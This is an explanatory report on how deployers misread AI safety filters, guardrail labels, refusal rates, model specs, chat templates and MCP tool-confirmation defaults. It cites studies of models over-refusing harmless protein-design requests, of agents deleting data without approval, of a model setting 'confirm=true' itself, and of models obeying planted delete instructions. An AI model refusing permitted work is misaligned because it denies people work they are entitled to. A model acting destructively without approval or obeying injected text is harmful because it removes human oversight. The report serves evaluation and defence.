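*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares seven systems on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Four are filters that developers use to clean training data: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words and two classifiers. The other three are guardrails, models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which its makers released with a safety benchmark.

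The sentences came from 102,727 English documents. Of the sentences, 72,659 had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, and the other 257,210 had passed all four. The paper gives the combined total as 308,308, but the two sets add up to 329,869. Each guardrail then classified each sentence as if a user had typed it.

Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

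kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because two filters that flag few texts will agree on most texts anyway. Suppose two filters each flag 1,000 out of 10,000 texts. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 82% of texts, mostly because neither would flag them. If they agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.33, and only 400 of each filter's 1,000 flags are shared.

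Llama Guard's kappa was 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed better with each other, at 0.60. A plain list of sexual words also agreed with Qwen3Guard better than Llama Guard did, with a kappa of 0.50, partly because the list had helped to select the sentences.

Kappa alone can't show whether two filters differ in their definitions of harm or in their thresholds. If one filter flags 20% of texts, and another flags half of those and nothing else, they could share a definition and differ only in threshold. Their kappa would be 0.62, about the same as for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

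The flagged categories suggest that definitions matter as well. Among the sentences that had passed all four filters, 69% of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy. For MD-Judge, 75% were for "representation and toxicity". Qwen3Guard's two largest categories were non-violent illegal acts and politically sensitive topics. All three guardrails use the same overall label, "unsafe", so a company that replaced MD-Judge with Llama Guard and kept its rule of blocking "unsafe" texts would enforce a different policy.

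Stranisci and colleagues attribute Llama Guard's low agreement to its categories, which come from Meta's usage policy. This is plausible, but the guardrails also differ in their training data and underlying models. The researchers also applied the guardrails, which normally check conversations, to isolated sentences from web pages.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of those the filters flagged. These figures are not error rates, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and because the students answered a different question, which was whether to remove a document given the harms of keeping it and of losing it. The students agreed with each other on 85% of their judgements (kappa 0.46).

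Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial filtering services between March and August 2024 for an earlier audit, *Lost in Moderation*. The table shows their results on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that they balanced so that half were hateful.

| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Hateful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
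| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Perspective comes from Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, so the most lenient and the strictest filters in the table were sold by the same corporate group. About 96% of Perspective's flags were correct in this test, compared with 63% of Google's. Both shares would be lower on ordinary traffic, where far fewer comments are hateful. Perspective had an advantage because Jigsaw published the Civil Comments dataset.

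On ToxiGen, a mostly machine-written set of subtler hate speech, Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful texts. But it scored a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. It ranked texts much better than it classified them, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that thresholds explain some of the errors elsewhere too.

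Deployers had little help in choosing a threshold. Perspective's documentation explained how to interpret a score of 0.7 versus 0.9, but most of the other services offered nothing similar. Google's documentation warned customers, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." The services have changed since 2024, so the error rates from that year are not a guide to choosing a filter now.

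### Three meanings of "high"

Many deployers never see a numerical score. They choose a setting such as "low", "medium" or "high", and the platform filters content accordingly. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offer such settings, but their documentation in 2025 defined "high" in three different ways.

Google's Gemini API sorts content by the probability that it is harmful. The setting "block only high" blocks content only if that probability is high. Google warned that the probability does not measure how severe the harm is. In its example, "The robot punched me" might be rated more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes worse violence.

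Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models on Azure sorts content by severity. Setting the threshold to "high" blocks only high-severity content and lets low- and medium-severity content through.

On Amazon Bedrock, "high" refers to the filter's strength. The system rates its confidence that a text is harmful. A high-strength filter blocks the text even if that confidence is low, while a low-strength filter blocks it only if confidence is high.

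Suppose our retailer sets all three to "high" and receives three messages. I invented the ratings in the table, and I assume for simplicity that the three services would give each message the same rating.

| Message | Probability of harm | Severity | Gemini | Azure | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mild but unmistakable insult | High | Low | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| An ambiguous remark that may be a death threat | Low | High | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
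| An explicit death threat | High | High | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Only the explicit threat gets the same treatment everywhere. An engineer who moved the retailer from Bedrock to Gemini and copied the word "high" would go from Bedrock's strictest setting to one of Gemini's most lenient. The closest match in Gemini would be "block low and above". Azure has no exact match because its scale measures severity, not the filter's confidence.

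OpenAI's moderation service gives text a score between 0 and 1 for each harm category. Its documentation describes the score as the model's confidence that the text violates OpenAI's policy for that category, so it doesn't measure how severe the content is or how likely it is to break a customer's own rules. When OpenAI released a new moderation model in September 2024, it said the scores now reflected probabilities more accurately and would be more consistent across future models. But its guide still warned that customers who set their own thresholds might have to recalibrate them as the model changed.

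OpenAI also advised customers to split long texts into pieces of under 2,000 characters. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, the company did not explain what to do if one piece is flagged and the next is not.

### What a refusal rate measures

Companies choosing a language model may look at how often it refuses requests. A high rate could suggest a safe model, or an unhelpful one. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in 47 sets of three that differed only in the target protein. The first request in each set concerned a harmless human protein, and the second concerned a protein from a dangerous pathogen. The third, "dual-use" request involved a toxin or an organism under the tightest controls.

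Each model received each request five times in May 2026, with the same system prompt. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The team also separately tested 15 requests that any well-designed model should refuse, because they were explicitly aimed at making something more harmful.

| Model | Harmless protein | Dual-use | All 141 requests | The 15 harmful requests |
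|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Weidener and colleagues argue that the overall refusal rate is a poor way to rank models for safety. They prefer Youden's J, the refusal rate for dual-use requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Grok scores highest, at 0.79, although six models refused more often overall. Kimi scores about 0.04 because it refused nearly everything. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 0.23, down from its predecessor's 0.67. It refused more than twice as many harmless requests as the older model, which had already refused every dual-use request.

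Youden's J is also flawed, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use request as a success. Those requests were framed as legitimate research, and a developer might reasonably decide to help with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a J of only 0.13 but refused 96% of the clearly harmful requests. GPT-5.4 Mini has a higher J and a higher overall refusal rate, yet it refused only about a tenth of the clearly harmful requests. This comparison is perhaps the study's best evidence against relying on the overall rate, but it rests on just 15 requests and a simple phrase-matching program that can miss hedged refusals.

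Reports of refusal rates also need to define "refusal". Across all models, 30.2% of responses declined or deflected the request. Adding responses that were empty, off-topic or only partly helpful raises the figure to 47.3%. The paper itself uses the term inconsistently. Its methods section counts non-responses as refusals but not deflections, while its results section counts deflections but not non-responses. The inconsistency barely affects the total here, but two developers who defined refusal differently could publish quite different rates for the same behaviour.

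It is also unclear whether the models or a filter around them produced the refusals. Almost all of the refusals from Anthropic's models gave the same reason, a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this points at least partly to a filter rather than to case-by-case decisions by the models. If so, a company that accessed the same model another way might see a different refusal rate.

A refusal rate also depends on the instructions a model receives. In a smaller test of five models with four alternative system prompts, refusal rates varied by at most 7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the three models from other companies. A deployer that writes its own system prompt therefore can't assume its product will refuse at the published rate.

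In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 publicly downloadable models on a wider range of requests. They measured how often each model refused harmless requests and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful ones. The two rates were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. On one test set, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests but still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did much better on both, with rates of 0.8% and 0.16%.

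Two other language models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, graded the answers. They agreed almost perfectly on which models refused harmless requests most, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation for harmful answers was only 0.36. On one test set, the Meta grader rated 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers harmful, and the Alibaba grader rated 1.12% harmful. The graders disagreed most about answers that gave indirect help or came with a warning. A deployer comparing two developers' figures for harmful answers would need to know which grader each developer used.

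Al Hasan and Biswas use the Meta grader for their main results. They report that one of them checked 50 cases in which the Meta and Alibaba graders disagreed, and agreed with the Meta grader in 47 and the Alibaba grader in 41. Those numbers can't both be right, because the person checking could agree with at most one grader in each case. The check therefore gives little reason to prefer either grader. Both graders were also among the models tested.

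### Disagreement and harm

None of these comparisons measured harm to users. The researchers chose the texts, often picking difficult ones, and mostly ran the systems with standard settings. A deployer may adjust its thresholds, combine several filters or have staff review the flags. It may also understand from the documentation what each label means, in which case two suppliers can disagree about a text without anyone misreading anything.

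Suppliers also have good reasons to define harm categories differently. A children's game and a medical service need different rules about sexual content, and countries have different laws. LionGuard 2's definition of hate uses eight traits drawn from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, including race, religion, age and disability. Sexuality is not among them, so the filter's instructions class abuse of gay people for their sexuality as an insult. Hartmann and colleagues, working in Germany, include LGBTQIA+ people among the groups that hate speech targets. Using one definition for both would make at least one of the filters less useful for its purpose.

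I think this justifies using different categories, but not giving them the same names without explanation. Singapore's taxonomy lists its eight traits, so a foreign customer can see that "hate" is narrower than they might expect. Hartmann and colleagues found that some commercial services did not clearly define their categories.

Another solution is to let the deployer supply the definitions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with each text and classifies the text by that policy. Chua and colleagues gave it Singapore's taxonomy directly, so they needed no conversion table. Its average F1 score was 81.65, the second highest of the 13 filters after Qwen3Guard's 82.26. But with this approach, the deployer depends on another company's model to interpret the written rules as intended.

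## Experiments on system prompts: one organization's instructions, another's model

A company that deploys another company's model writes its instructions in ordinary language, and the model follows those instructions according to rules its developer trained into it. Those rules determine which instructions take priority, which ones the model should ignore, and how it should treat claims it cannot check. A deployer that doesn't know the rules can write a clear system prompt and still get a product that differs from the one it described.

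Some developers publish their rules in documents called model specifications, or model specs. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun publishing these documents with little independent guidance on how to write them. The specs from OpenAI and Anthropic rank the parties in much the same order but differ in how the model should apply that order.

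### Who outranks whom

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products. Instructions from "developers", OpenAI's word for customers who build on its API, rank next, followed by instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and the model can set them aside based on context alone.

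OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers can direct their applications within them, and users can direct the work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

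Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the deployer an "operator". *Understanding Principals*, a chapter in a web edition of the constitution, names Anthropic, operators and users as the three parties whose instructions count, and gives Anthropic the highest authority. Operators generally get more trust than users, but the order is less strict than OpenAI's because users have some protections that an operator cannot remove.

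| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Claude's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a deployer can unlock | Definitive medical, legal or financial advice, for example | Some behaviour that is off by default, which it can also let users unlock |
| What a deployer can forbid | Off-topic answers, or promoting a competitor's products | Most things, if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason |
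| What a deployer cannot change | Bans on weapons instructions and on reproducing copyrighted books, among others | Bans on the gravest harms, and the duty to give basic safety information when a life is at risk |

Differences in terminology can also cause misreadings. Most deployers call their own instructions the "system prompt", but in OpenAI's Spec a "system message" comes from OpenAI, and the deployer's instructions are a "developer message". An engineer who reads that system messages outrank developer messages could wrongly conclude that her company's system prompt can lift a system-level rule, such as the one against erotica. OpenAI also notes that developers may not know what its system messages contain, or even that there are any.

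In one of OpenAI's examples, a deployer's permission has no effect. The deployer tells the model that it is a library assistant and can output any book in full. When a user asks for a children's book, the model should decline because the rule on creators' rights is at root level. A real library might have a licence for the book, but writing "you can output any book" would not convey that in a form the model could act on.

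### Quotation marks and version dates

A deployer's instruction can also lose its authority because of how it is formatted. Suppose our retailer pastes its refund policy into the prompt in quotation marks or as JSON, a common data format. The policy includes the line "Never refund more than £200." Under OpenAI's Spec, text in quotation marks or JSON has no authority by default, whichever message it appears in. The model should treat the line as information unless there is an instruction outside the quoted text or JSON to follow the policy.

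OpenAI has a good reason for this rule, because quoted text often comes from strangers, and a web page or customer review may contain instructions meant to hijack the model. But most writers use quotation marks only to show where a text begins and ends. The retailer intended its refund policy as a binding limit, but the model received it as a fact about the company. This mismatch may not always cause trouble, because the Spec also tells the model to consider what the deployer evidently wanted. The retailer can remove the doubt by adding "Follow the refund policy below" in unquoted text.

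The rules a model follows also change while system prompts stay the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an 18 August 2026 update to the Spec that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The next update came on 29 October. According to Mowshowitz, it moved the rule on controlling side effects, such as sending emails or spending money, from root level to user level. This turned a rule that no deployer could override into a default that deployers and users can change. The practical effect may be small, since they could already agree with the model in advance on what it was allowed to do.

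A retailer that checks the latest Spec may be reading the wrong version. Under the 2025 version, a model should follow the version it was trained on and ignore earlier and later ones. If the retailer's agent runs on a model from early 2026, the October 2026 version describes a different model.

### "All users are verified clinicians"

Suppose a company sells a drug reference tool to hospitals, and its system prompt says, "All users are verified clinicians." The company may have checked every user against a medical register or only asked them to tick a box. The model receives the same sentence in both cases and cannot check it.

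Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the effect of the sentence depends on which rule it conflicts with. By default, the model should offer medical information without the definitive advice that a licensed professional would give, and should add a short disclaimer. This default is at developer level, so the deployer can lift it but a user can't, even a doctor who types "I am a verified clinician" into the chat.

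But OpenAI requires deployers to override such defaults explicitly, and the sentence about clinicians doesn't mention advice. A model that applied the rule strictly would keep the disclaimers, while one that inferred the deployer's intent would probably drop them, because doctors don't need to be told to see a doctor. The deployer would do better to write, "Users are clinicians. Give specific dosing recommendations, without disclaimers."

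The sentence makes no difference for some requests, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen in quantity. OpenAI's rule against giving detailed instructions for this is at root level and has no exception for professionals, though the model can still discuss the pathogen in general terms.

A question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller is harder, because it could come from a toxicologist or from someone planning suicide. When a request is ambiguous and no other rule forbids an answer, OpenAI tells the model to assume good intentions. It also tells the model never to ask users to explain their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. But a separate root rule requires a supportive, safety-minded response if the context strongly suggests that the user's life is at risk. A nurse who adds that she can't face another shift may therefore get a crisis line number, even though the deployer's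 claim about her was true.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its constitution says that because Claude usually cannot verify who it is talking to, it should imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message in a given setting, and choose the response that would be best across all of them. The deployer's sentence changes that range, since people using a hospital tool are more likely to be clinicians than people using a public chatbot are. Claude can give more latitude on medication doses when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, but it should remember that people sometimes pretend to be doctors.

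How much the sentence counts then depends on the stakes. Under the constitution, Claude should examine instructions that unlock behaviour more closely than instructions that restrict it, and give deployers less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. The pathogen request is one of these, whatever the system prompt contains.

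Both companies' models should therefore answer an ordinary dosing question from this tool and refuse the pathogen request. For requests between these extremes, an explicit permission from the deployer matters most with OpenAI's model, while with Anthropic's it helps if the deployer explains how it verified its users, because that makes its claim about them more plausible. If a company copied its prompt from one model to the other, the part that had been most effective might no longer work.

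The claim can still be false under either approach. If a hospital password leaks, the model will still treat anyone who uses it as a clinician. Only the deployer can check the claim, and a usage policy may require it to.

### Different meanings or unreliable models

The published rules describe what developers intend, but models don't always comply. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude. So when a model ignores a deployer's instruction, the developer may have ranked that instruction lower than the deployer expected, or the model may have failed to follow the developer's rules.

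Running the same test many times can help researchers tell whether models interpret a system prompt differently or follow it unreliably. For example, a system prompt might forbid discussing doses, and a user might claim there is an emergency. If one model refuses in all 100 runs and another answers in all 100, they probably interpret the prompt differently. If a third answers in 55, it is unreliable, and rewording the prompt may or may not help. A model can also make the same mistake every time, so researchers also need to compare its behaviour with the developer's published rules.

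*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Spec. Such tests measure reliability, because they take one developer's meaning as correct. A Claude model could score badly on them by following Anthropic's constitution faithfully, just as a filter can score badly on a test built around another company's harm categories. A good score for an OpenAI model would not show that deployers understand the Spec.

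RefusalBench, the protein-design study described earlier, comes closer to comparing how different models interpret a system prompt. Changing the system prompt had little effect on refusals by the two Anthropic models and a large effect on the other three. But the study measured refusals, not which instructions a model followed when the deployer's and the user's conflicted, and a filter may explain some of the Anthropic results. A filter that doesn't receive the system prompt would produce the same steady refusal rates as a model that gives the prompt little weight.

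This is weak evidence that the same instruction has different meanings in different models. The main evidence for such a difference is the published rules, which do differ. A deployer that changes models has reason to retest its prompt with deliberately conflicting instructions in it.

### Chat templates

All these rankings depend on the model distinguishing whose words are whose. A language model receives a conversation as one sequence of text. Software inserts special markers to show where the system prompt ends, where the user's message begins and where the model should reply. This format is called a chat template, and each family of models has its own.

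A company that rents a model through an API normally labels each message with its source, and the provider adds the markers. A company that downloads a model and runs it must make sure its own software uses the right template. If it doesn't, the model will usually still produce fluent answers, so the error is easy to miss.

The markers matter for safety because a model learns to refuse harmful requests in conversations that contain them. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 2-Chat, a downloadable model from 2023, with and without its markers. They used 400 harmful requests of kinds that had proved difficult for such models. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only answers with the worst grade as harmful.

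| Wording around the request | With markers | Without markers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 2.75% harmful | 11.75% harmful |
| Alpaca, a widely used format | 4.75% harmful | 16.25% harmful |

The two Alpaca versions differ only in the markers, so they give the cleanest comparison. Leaving the markers out raised the number of harmful answers from 19 to 65. But on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 blunter requests, at most one got a harmful answer in either format. A deployer that checked its software with AdvBench would have missed the problem.

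A deployer misreads a developer's safety results if it assumes they describe the model in any format. That mistake comes before the software drops the markers, which loses a signal but is not itself a misreading. According to Lyu and colleagues, Meta ran all the safety evaluations in its Llama 2-Chat report with a recommended safety prompt in place. The results applied to the model together with that prompt, and a deployer that omitted it had no reason to expect the same results.

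A company adapting the model could also make it more harmful by taking "use this safety prompt" to cover training as well. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on school mathematics problems. When they included the safety prompt in both training and use, harmful answers rose from none to 18.08%. When they added it only in use, the rate was 1.08%, though the model solved slightly fewer of the mathematics problems (30.0% against 33.5%).

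*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The researchers took students that already had safety training, distilled them on about 15,000 harmless instructions, with or without chat markers, and then tested them all with markers. The table shows, for each model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where its safety fell most.

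| Student model and test | Before | Distilled without markers | Distilled with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |

Distilling with the markers also made the students better at following ordinary instructions, so a company has a commercial reason to choose the less safe option. Because every test used the markers, the study does not show what happens when a deployer's software gets the format wrong.

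Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but their own figures suggest that the combination of the teacher's and student's formats matters more. They also tried giving markers to only the teacher or only the student, with Llama and Gemma on two tests each. In three of the four comparisons, both mixed arrangements were safer than either arrangement with matching formats. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's rate was 18.33% when only the student had markers and 51.36% when both did. Perhaps a mismatch weakens the imitation, so the student changes less and keeps more of its safety training.

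In either case, the developer's safety results for the original small model no longer apply to the distilled one, even though the new training data contained nothing harmful. A deployer that takes "distilled from a safety-trained model" as a promise of safety would be relying on a test of a different model.

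## Measurements of deployed tools: who asks before a destructive action

An agent that can use other companies' tools can delete records, send emails and pay out money. If the model misunderstands a request, the person asked to approve the tool call may be the only one who can stop it. The *Tools* chapter of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts. The company that runs the tool and the company that runs the application can each expect the other to ask for confirmation.

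Much MCP software is open source, and many servers describe their tools to anyone who connects, so researchers can examine both the producer's and the receiver's software. This was not possible in the comparisons of filters and models. Source code shows what software will do by default, but not how often users lose anything as a result.

### Labels for tools and questions for users

MCP's four annotations, the labels that a server can attach to a tool, each bear on a different decision by the host.

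| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed if missing | Possible use by a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| Destructive | If it makes changes, can it do more than add things? | Yes | Warn the user first |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | Does it reach outside systems? | Yes | Check its output for hostile content |

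The destructive label applies only to tools that aren't read-only. What the open-world label means depends on where the server runs, because "outside" could mean beyond the company's network or beyond the user's own computer.

With these defaults, a cautious host already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so labelling it "destructive" adds little. Such a host changes its behavior in response to reassuring labels, like "read-only", which are also the ones that cause harm if they are wrong. This is why MCP has a rule against relying on annotations from untrusted servers, but each host decides which servers to trust. In practice, most hosts trust any server the user has installed, according to MCP's own blog.

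A server can also put a question to the user through the host, which MCP calls elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. With each request, the host declares whether it can relay questions, and of what kind.
2. If the server needs an answer before it runs a tool, it returns a question instead of a result.
3. The host shows the question to the user, who can accept, decline or dismiss it.
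4. The host repeats the tool call with the answer attached.

Before the July 2026 version of the protocol introduced this sequence, servers sent their questions as separate requests, according to a blog post about the protocol's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The answers are easy to misread. When a server asks the user to open a link, for example to a payment page, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open it. A server that treated "accept" as proof of payment would be wrong whenever someone closed the page without paying. "Cancel" can mean that the user dismissed the question or that the browser failed to load, so it does not show that anyone refused.

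The two companies can also mean different people by "the user". Suppose the payments company behind our retailer's refund tool adds the question "Do you approve this refund?", intending it for the retailer's staff. In a customer-service chat, the host would show the question to the customer, who would probably say yes.

The specification requires a server to handle a host that cannot relay its question, but it doesn't state whether the server should then run the tool anyway (fail open) or refuse (fail closed).

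### A confirmation that never runs

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database server from MCP's official registry with a tool that deletes an entire database. The server's code asks the user to confirm through elicitation, but if that request fails, the deletion goes ahead anyway.

Suppose a programmer connects this server to Cline, a coding assistant, and asks Cline to clear out some test data. The model mistakenly calls the tool that deletes the whole database. Cline forwards the call without asking the programmer, which is its default for MCP calls. The server checks whether Cline can relay a question to the programmer, finds that it can't, and deletes the database.

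Cline gave accurate information about what it could do. The server's code treated "this host cannot relay questions" as if it meant "nobody needs to approve this", which is a misreading of a default. With other hosts, the same server would be safer:

| Host, with default settings | Asks before MCP calls | Relays the server's question | Chances for the user to stop the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
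| VS Code | Yes | Yes | Two |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | No | One, from the host |
| Goose | No | Yes | One, from the server |
| Cline | No | No | None |

The server cannot distinguish Gemini CLI from Cline, because neither relays questions and MCP gives a host no way to declare that it asks users itself. Yao and colleagues examined 41 hosts, and 26 of them leave the user in the same position as Cline does.

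A server that controls QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", according to its documentation. This is rare direct evidence of a misreading, because it records what the server's author believed. MCP recommends that hosts ask for confirmation, and the author took this as a description of what hosts do. A server for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, also proceeds by default when it can't ask for confirmation.

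### What servers do

Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry to find out how common such arrangements are. They took the 200 most popular and chose 800 at random from the rest. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

Yao and colleagues used a program to search the code for tools that looked destructive, and it flagged 1,995. They set aside 100 that they had used to develop the program, which left 1,895. Two language models from different companies then each read the code for 366 of these, and a third model settled their disagreements. The models classified 269 of the 366 as destructive. In 40 repositories where the models listed every tool, the program had failed to flag 83% of the destructive ones, so Yao and colleagues included these missed tools in their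 estimates.

| What the server does before a destructive action | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| Labels the tool destructive, but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

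An estimated 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). The split between the first two rows is much less certain, because the interval for the 70% is 43% to 88%.

Two people checked 60 of the classified tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58 of them. They disagreed with the models more about what counts as destructive. In five cases, the models had included an action that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Applying the people's standard would remove about 12% of the tools counted as destructive.

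The third row of the table involves a different kind of misreading. A tool might refuse to delete anything unless the call includes "confirm=true". The tool's author presumably intends this to mean that the user has agreed, but the model can fill in the field itself. When a user asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to delete a note from a harmless test server, the model set the field on its first attempt in 135 of 160 runs, without checking with the user. The user had arguably confirmed already by asking for the deletion, but the server would receive the same value if the model had chosen the wrong note.

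Elicitation, in which a server asks the user a question through the host, is rare. Yao and colleagues read the code of all 36 repositories that mention it and found 168 tools, in 19 repositories, that use it by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 38 of these tools refuse to act, 30 run anyway, and 100 accept a confirmation that the model can supply instead, so most of them can act without the user's answer.

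### What hosts do

The 41 hosts are open-source projects, mostly popular. Of these, 25 are applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 are toolkits that developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced how each host's code handles an ordinary tool call. A second agent, from another company, repeated this for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result every time.

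Seven of the 41 hosts ask the user before ordinary MCP calls. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the tool's annotations to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code uses a language model. The other 32 hosts, made up of 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 toolkits, have no approval step by default. An earlier study by Majeed and colleagues, which Yao and colleagues cite, found an approval step in 37.2% of MCP applications on GitHub.

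Yao and colleagues also ran seven of the hosts with their test server. The results matched their reading of the code, except that the released version of one host, opencode, did not yet relay questions. In further runs, the text that the agents read contained a planted instruction to delete something else, and four of five low-cost models sometimes followed it.

Our retailer would probably build its agent with a toolkit. Toolkit makers deliberately leave approval to the developer, and 12 of the 16 toolkits provide an option for it or a place to add one. The retailer would be wrong to assume that either the toolkit or the payments company would ask for approval before a large refund, unless it had chosen an unusually cautious tool.

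For 39 of the 41 hosts, labelling a tool "destructive" made no difference to whether it ran. Some of these hosts ask for confirmation before running nearly every tool, and the rest never ask. Much of this isn't misreading in the strict sense, because a host that never reads a label isn't misinterpreting it. Any misreading would be by a server author who adds the label believing that hosts will act on it, and code can't show what that author believed.

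### Combining the two sides

Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether anyone would have to approve a call. Nobody would have to in 60.7% of the pairs with applications, or in 74.9% of pairs when the toolkits are included. Most approval requests come from the host. In pairs with applications, the host asks in 31.9% of cases and the server asks or refuses in 3.3%.

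These percentages count combinations of software, not users or calls, so a little-used chat program counts as much as VS Code. They also depend on which hosts are in the sample. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure for applications from 60.7% to 47.5%, which implies that those seven almost always ask. Yao and colleagues relied on documentation for these seven because they could not read the code. Companies can also turn approval on, and users can turn it off by choosing "always allow".

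The study compares three remedies. The table gives the results for the 25 applications. The last column covers a separate set of tools that the search program had flagged but turned out to be harmless.

| Change | Destructive tools run without approval | Server refuses because it can't ask | User has to approve harmless tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
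| Every host asks unless a label marks the tool read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has approved | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying elicitation helps little because so few tools use it. If every destructive tool failed closed, none would run without approval, but most would not run at all with today's hosts. Tools would refuse even in cases where the host had already asked and the user had said yes, because the server cannot detect this. Such cases make up 14.4% of all pairs when the toolkits are included.

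The most effective remedy is for hosts to follow MCP's own defaults and ask for approval before running any tool that isn't labeled harmless. Users would then also have to approve harmless tools in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. People who see that many prompts may stop reading them, and the study measures only whether a prompt exists. The gain may also be smaller, because the unapproved share across all hosts would be at least 10.6%, not 5.4%, if the tools that the search program missed were included.

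The remaining 5.4% are tools that the study classified as destructive but whose servers label them read-only or non-destructive. Yao and colleagues describe these labels as wrong, which would make them false signals. But some developers may have chosen them honestly. MCP contrasts "destructive" with "additive", while Yao and colleagues also count sending messages and moving money as destructive. An email tool's developer could reasonably think that sending an email only adds something and label the tool non-destructive. A host that took this label as permission to skip the prompt would then be misreading it.

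### How many tools carry labels

The number of unnecessary prompts depends on how many harmless tools have labels. Two studies counted labels and got very different results.

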